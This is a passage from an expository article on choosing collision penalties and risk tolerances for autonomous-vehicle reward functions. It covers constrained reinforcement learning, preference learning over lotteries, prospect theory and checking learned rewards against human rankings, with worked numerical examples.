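A designer can also state the highest acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm find the penalty, an approach called constrained reinforcement learning. In its usual form, described by Li and Okhrin (2025) in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J(π) among those whose expected cost D(π) is at most a limit η. If the cost is 1 for each collision, D(π) is the expected number of collisions per trip.

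A common method gives the cost a price, λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises, and the λ that minimises,

J(π) − λ × (D(π) − η)

where λ can't be negative. In practice the algorithm keeps adjusting both. It improves the policy at the current price, raises λ if the cost is above the limit, and lowers λ if the cost is below it.

At any fixed λ, the term λη is the same for every policy, including staying parked, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest, J(π) − λD(π), is the expected return under an ordinary reward function that deducts λ for each collision. The multiplier therefore implies an indifference point. If arriving returns 1, parking 0 and a crash −λ, then

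p = λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 79,999.5, this is the same p as before.

But training may settle on a very different λ. Suppose a car can drive fast, for an average reward of 1 per trip and one crash in 50,000 trips, or slowly, for 0.9 and one crash in 200,000. The cap is one crash in 80,000. The best policy under the cap drives fast on half its trips and slowly on the other half. For that mixture to be optimal, λ has to make the two styles equally good:

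λ = (1 − 0.9) / (1/50,000 − 1/200,000) ≈ 6,700

On 10 km trips, the car has one crash per 800,000 km, as the cap requires. Yet a reward function with a penalty of 6,700 would still rate driving above parking until the crash rate reached one per 67,000 km. The multiplier λ measures how much reward the car has to give up to avoid one more crash, which depends on the roads and on what the car can do. If the fast style also met the cap, λ would fall to zero.

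This makes it risky to take λ from one simulator and use it as a fixed penalty elsewhere. But λ is a useful check on the cap. If people consider a crash as bad as losing 80,000 trips, and the car could avoid a crash by giving up the equivalent of 6,700 trips, the cap is too loose and the car should drive slowly all the time.

Unlike a fixed penalty, constrained training can also recover from a policy that keeps the car parked. A parked car has no collisions, so the algorithm lowers the penalty λ until driving earns more reward than parking again. The cap on crashes is still hard to verify, because showing with 95% confidence that a policy crashes on at most one trip in 80,000 takes about 240,000 trips without a crash.

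Li and Okhrin capped a measure of risk that gives more frequent feedback than actual crashes. They calculated the risk of each possible collision by multiplying its estimated probability by its estimated harm. The measure combines the average of these risks across road users, how unequal the risks are, and the worst possible harm. They trained simulated cars on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested them on 75 new ones.

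| How training treated the cost | Average risk to others | Average risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Deducted it from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Capped it at 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Capped it at 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Capped it at 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The tightest cap reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with ignoring the cost. The differences between the three caps are less certain because the results varied widely (the standard deviation at the tightest cap was 0.074, larger than the average). Deducting the cost from the reward worked less well than capping it, but a larger deduction might have worked as well, because a cap also works by penalizing the cost.

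The agents didn't always learn to obey the cap. When it was set at 1.0, only the full system learned to stay within it during training. One of the versions that failed lacked the network's memory of earlier moments. Another lacked a technique that replays rare, high-risk moments more often, so it saw costs near zero most of the time and had little to learn from. Actual crashes would be even rarer than those high-risk moments.

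The study caps a risk score at limits that Li and Okhrin chose themselves, so it doesn't test a human-derived collision rate. Its reward function gives 25 for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If parking returns 0, these terms alone give indifference points of p = 0.29 for vehicles and 0.375 for pedestrians and cyclists, far below any human target. The constraint further penalizes risky driving, so a fair test of the whole objective would also need the final λ.

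### Learning the penalty from people's choices

Designers can also learn a reward function from people's choices, but the choices have to involve risk. Otherwise the usual Bradley–Terry model derives p from noise in the answers, as in the earlier example.

Questions about lotteries solve this problem. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that multiplies the difference in value between two options by a number, β. A higher β means more consistent answers. Suppose a person chooses between staying parked and a drive that arrives with probability q and otherwise crashes. When q equals the person's indifference point, the two options have equal value, so the person picks each half the time, whatever β is. With noisier answers (a lower β), the person's choices shift more gradually as q passes the indifference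 point, but the point itself stays the same.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a method for choosing the terms of a reward function and fitting their weights. The designer lists the aims of the task, finds measurable variables for them, and selects a small set using a diagram of which variables cause which. The method then fits the weights using answers to "would you rather" questions about pairs of imaginary trajectories. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the next question divides the remaining set through its middle.

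The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of reward terms and κ grows with the precision required. Because this growth is only logarithmic in κ, the method suits very unequal weights. If a crash has a weight of 1 in the 10 km example, an arrival has a weight of 0.0000125, so the permitted error must be about one millionth. With two reward terms, that takes only about 2.7 times as many questions as a permitted error of, for example, one hundredth, although it is 10,000 times as precise.

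Shi and Knox ask only about guaranteed outcomes. If the quantities vary, such questions can reveal more than a ranking, for example that someone considers a scrape as bad as arriving two hours late. But Dyer and Sarin's work implies that trade-offs between guaranteed outcomes give the right risk tolerance only if the person has no separate dislike of gambling. For crashes, the question is also absurd, because the person would have to consider accepting a guaranteed crash in exchange for 80,000 completed trips.

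The method could handle lotteries with little change. When a reward function is a weighted sum, a lottery's expected return depends only on the average of each term. A drive with a one in 80,000 chance of crashing counts as 0.9999875 arrivals and 0.0000125 crashes. A choice between that drive and parking then rules out weights as any other answer does. Shi and Knox don't apply the method to lotteries, and they report no experiments.

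The method never asks a question that earlier answers have already settled, though, so the answers can't contradict one another and reveal a mistake. If someone misjudges a tiny probability, the method discards the correct weights with no sign of an error. A designer could repeat some questions in a different form to catch such mistakes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also describe fitting weights without assuming noisy answers, by keeping every set of weights that agrees with the choices so far. With lotteries, this would give a range for the crash penalty. If arriving returns 1 and someone accepts a risk of one crash in 100,000 trips but refuses one in 50,000, the penalty must be between about 50,000 and 100,000.

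### When people don't maximise expected utility

All these methods assume that people judge lotteries by expected utility, which they often don't. Tung and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot had seven basic actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers ran each action 50 times in each scene to find its range of outcomes, and scored each outcome on five features: the robot's progress, how smoothly it moved, its distance from pedestrians, how far it made them deviate, and the number of collisions.

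Simulated users then chose between pairs of actions. One user maximised expected utility, and two others followed cumulative prospect theory. One of these two had Tversky and Kahneman's original settings and treated a 1% chance of a loss as about 6%. The other had stronger settings and treated it as about 12%.

Tung and colleagues trained two kinds of learner on the choices. One assumed that the user maximised expected utility, and the other estimated the user's prospect-theory settings along with the reward weights. They then measured regret in scenes kept out of training. Regret is the value lost when the learned model picks the action instead of the user. For the user who maximised expected utility, the simpler learner had lower regret, because the extra settings only made learning less efficient. For both prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory learner had substantially lower regret,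 which fell steadily as it saw more choices. Tung and colleagues plot these results as curves averaged over five runs and don't state the regret in numbers.

The results show that the wrong model of choice can distort a learned reward, but they don't show which model fits real people. The method still needs to be tested on people. Each action was run only 50 times, so the smallest probability above zero was 2%, and the experiment can't show how well either learner would handle a one in 80,000 chance of a crash.

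The choice of learner can change the collision penalty considerably. If arriving has a return of 1, parking has a return of 0, and a person accepts a crash on at most one trip in 1,000, a learner that assumes expected utility would set the penalty at 999, while the mixed correction for prospect theory would reduce it to about 52.

Researchers faced a similar ambiguity earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. A driver may leave a wide gap because they think a crash would be terrible, overestimate its probability, or dislike uncertainty. A method that assumes the driver maximizes expected return has to attribute all of this caution to the reward. Models of drivers have since allowed for attitudes to risk. For example, Sun, Zhan, Hu and Tomizuka used cumulative prospect theory in a 2019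 study. Tung and colleagues say the theory's role in learning rewards from preferences is still underexplored.

### Checking the new reward function

However a designer chooses the penalty, it helps to compare the finished reward function with people's rankings. Muslimani and colleagues tested whether their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well the two agree, helps designers choose between reward functions. Their 11 participants, all experienced in reinforcement learning, worked on a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water.

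Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert but in fact based on the task's own performance measure. They then chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw each function's coefficient. Adding a plot comparing the rankings raised this to 95%. With the coefficient alone, their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. These gains don't account for the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

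The participants' ranking contained only single trajectories, so the study didn't test whether the coefficient helps people find the right risk tolerance. A ranking can also include lotteries, but a reward function could still score high on the coefficient and have a serious error. Suppose the ranking in the 10 km example includes arriving, parking, crashing and two drives with crash risks of one in 160,000 and one in 40,000. At the target risk tolerance, the safer drive should rank above parking and the riskier one below it. A crash return of −80,000 produces that order because it gives the drives expected returns of 0.5 and −1.

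If the crash return is only −1, the reward function still ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly. The one error is ranking the riskier drive above parking, so the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, even though the crash penalty is too small by a factor of 80,000. A designer who uses the coefficient should therefore also check how the reward function ranks parking against drives just above and just below the target risk.
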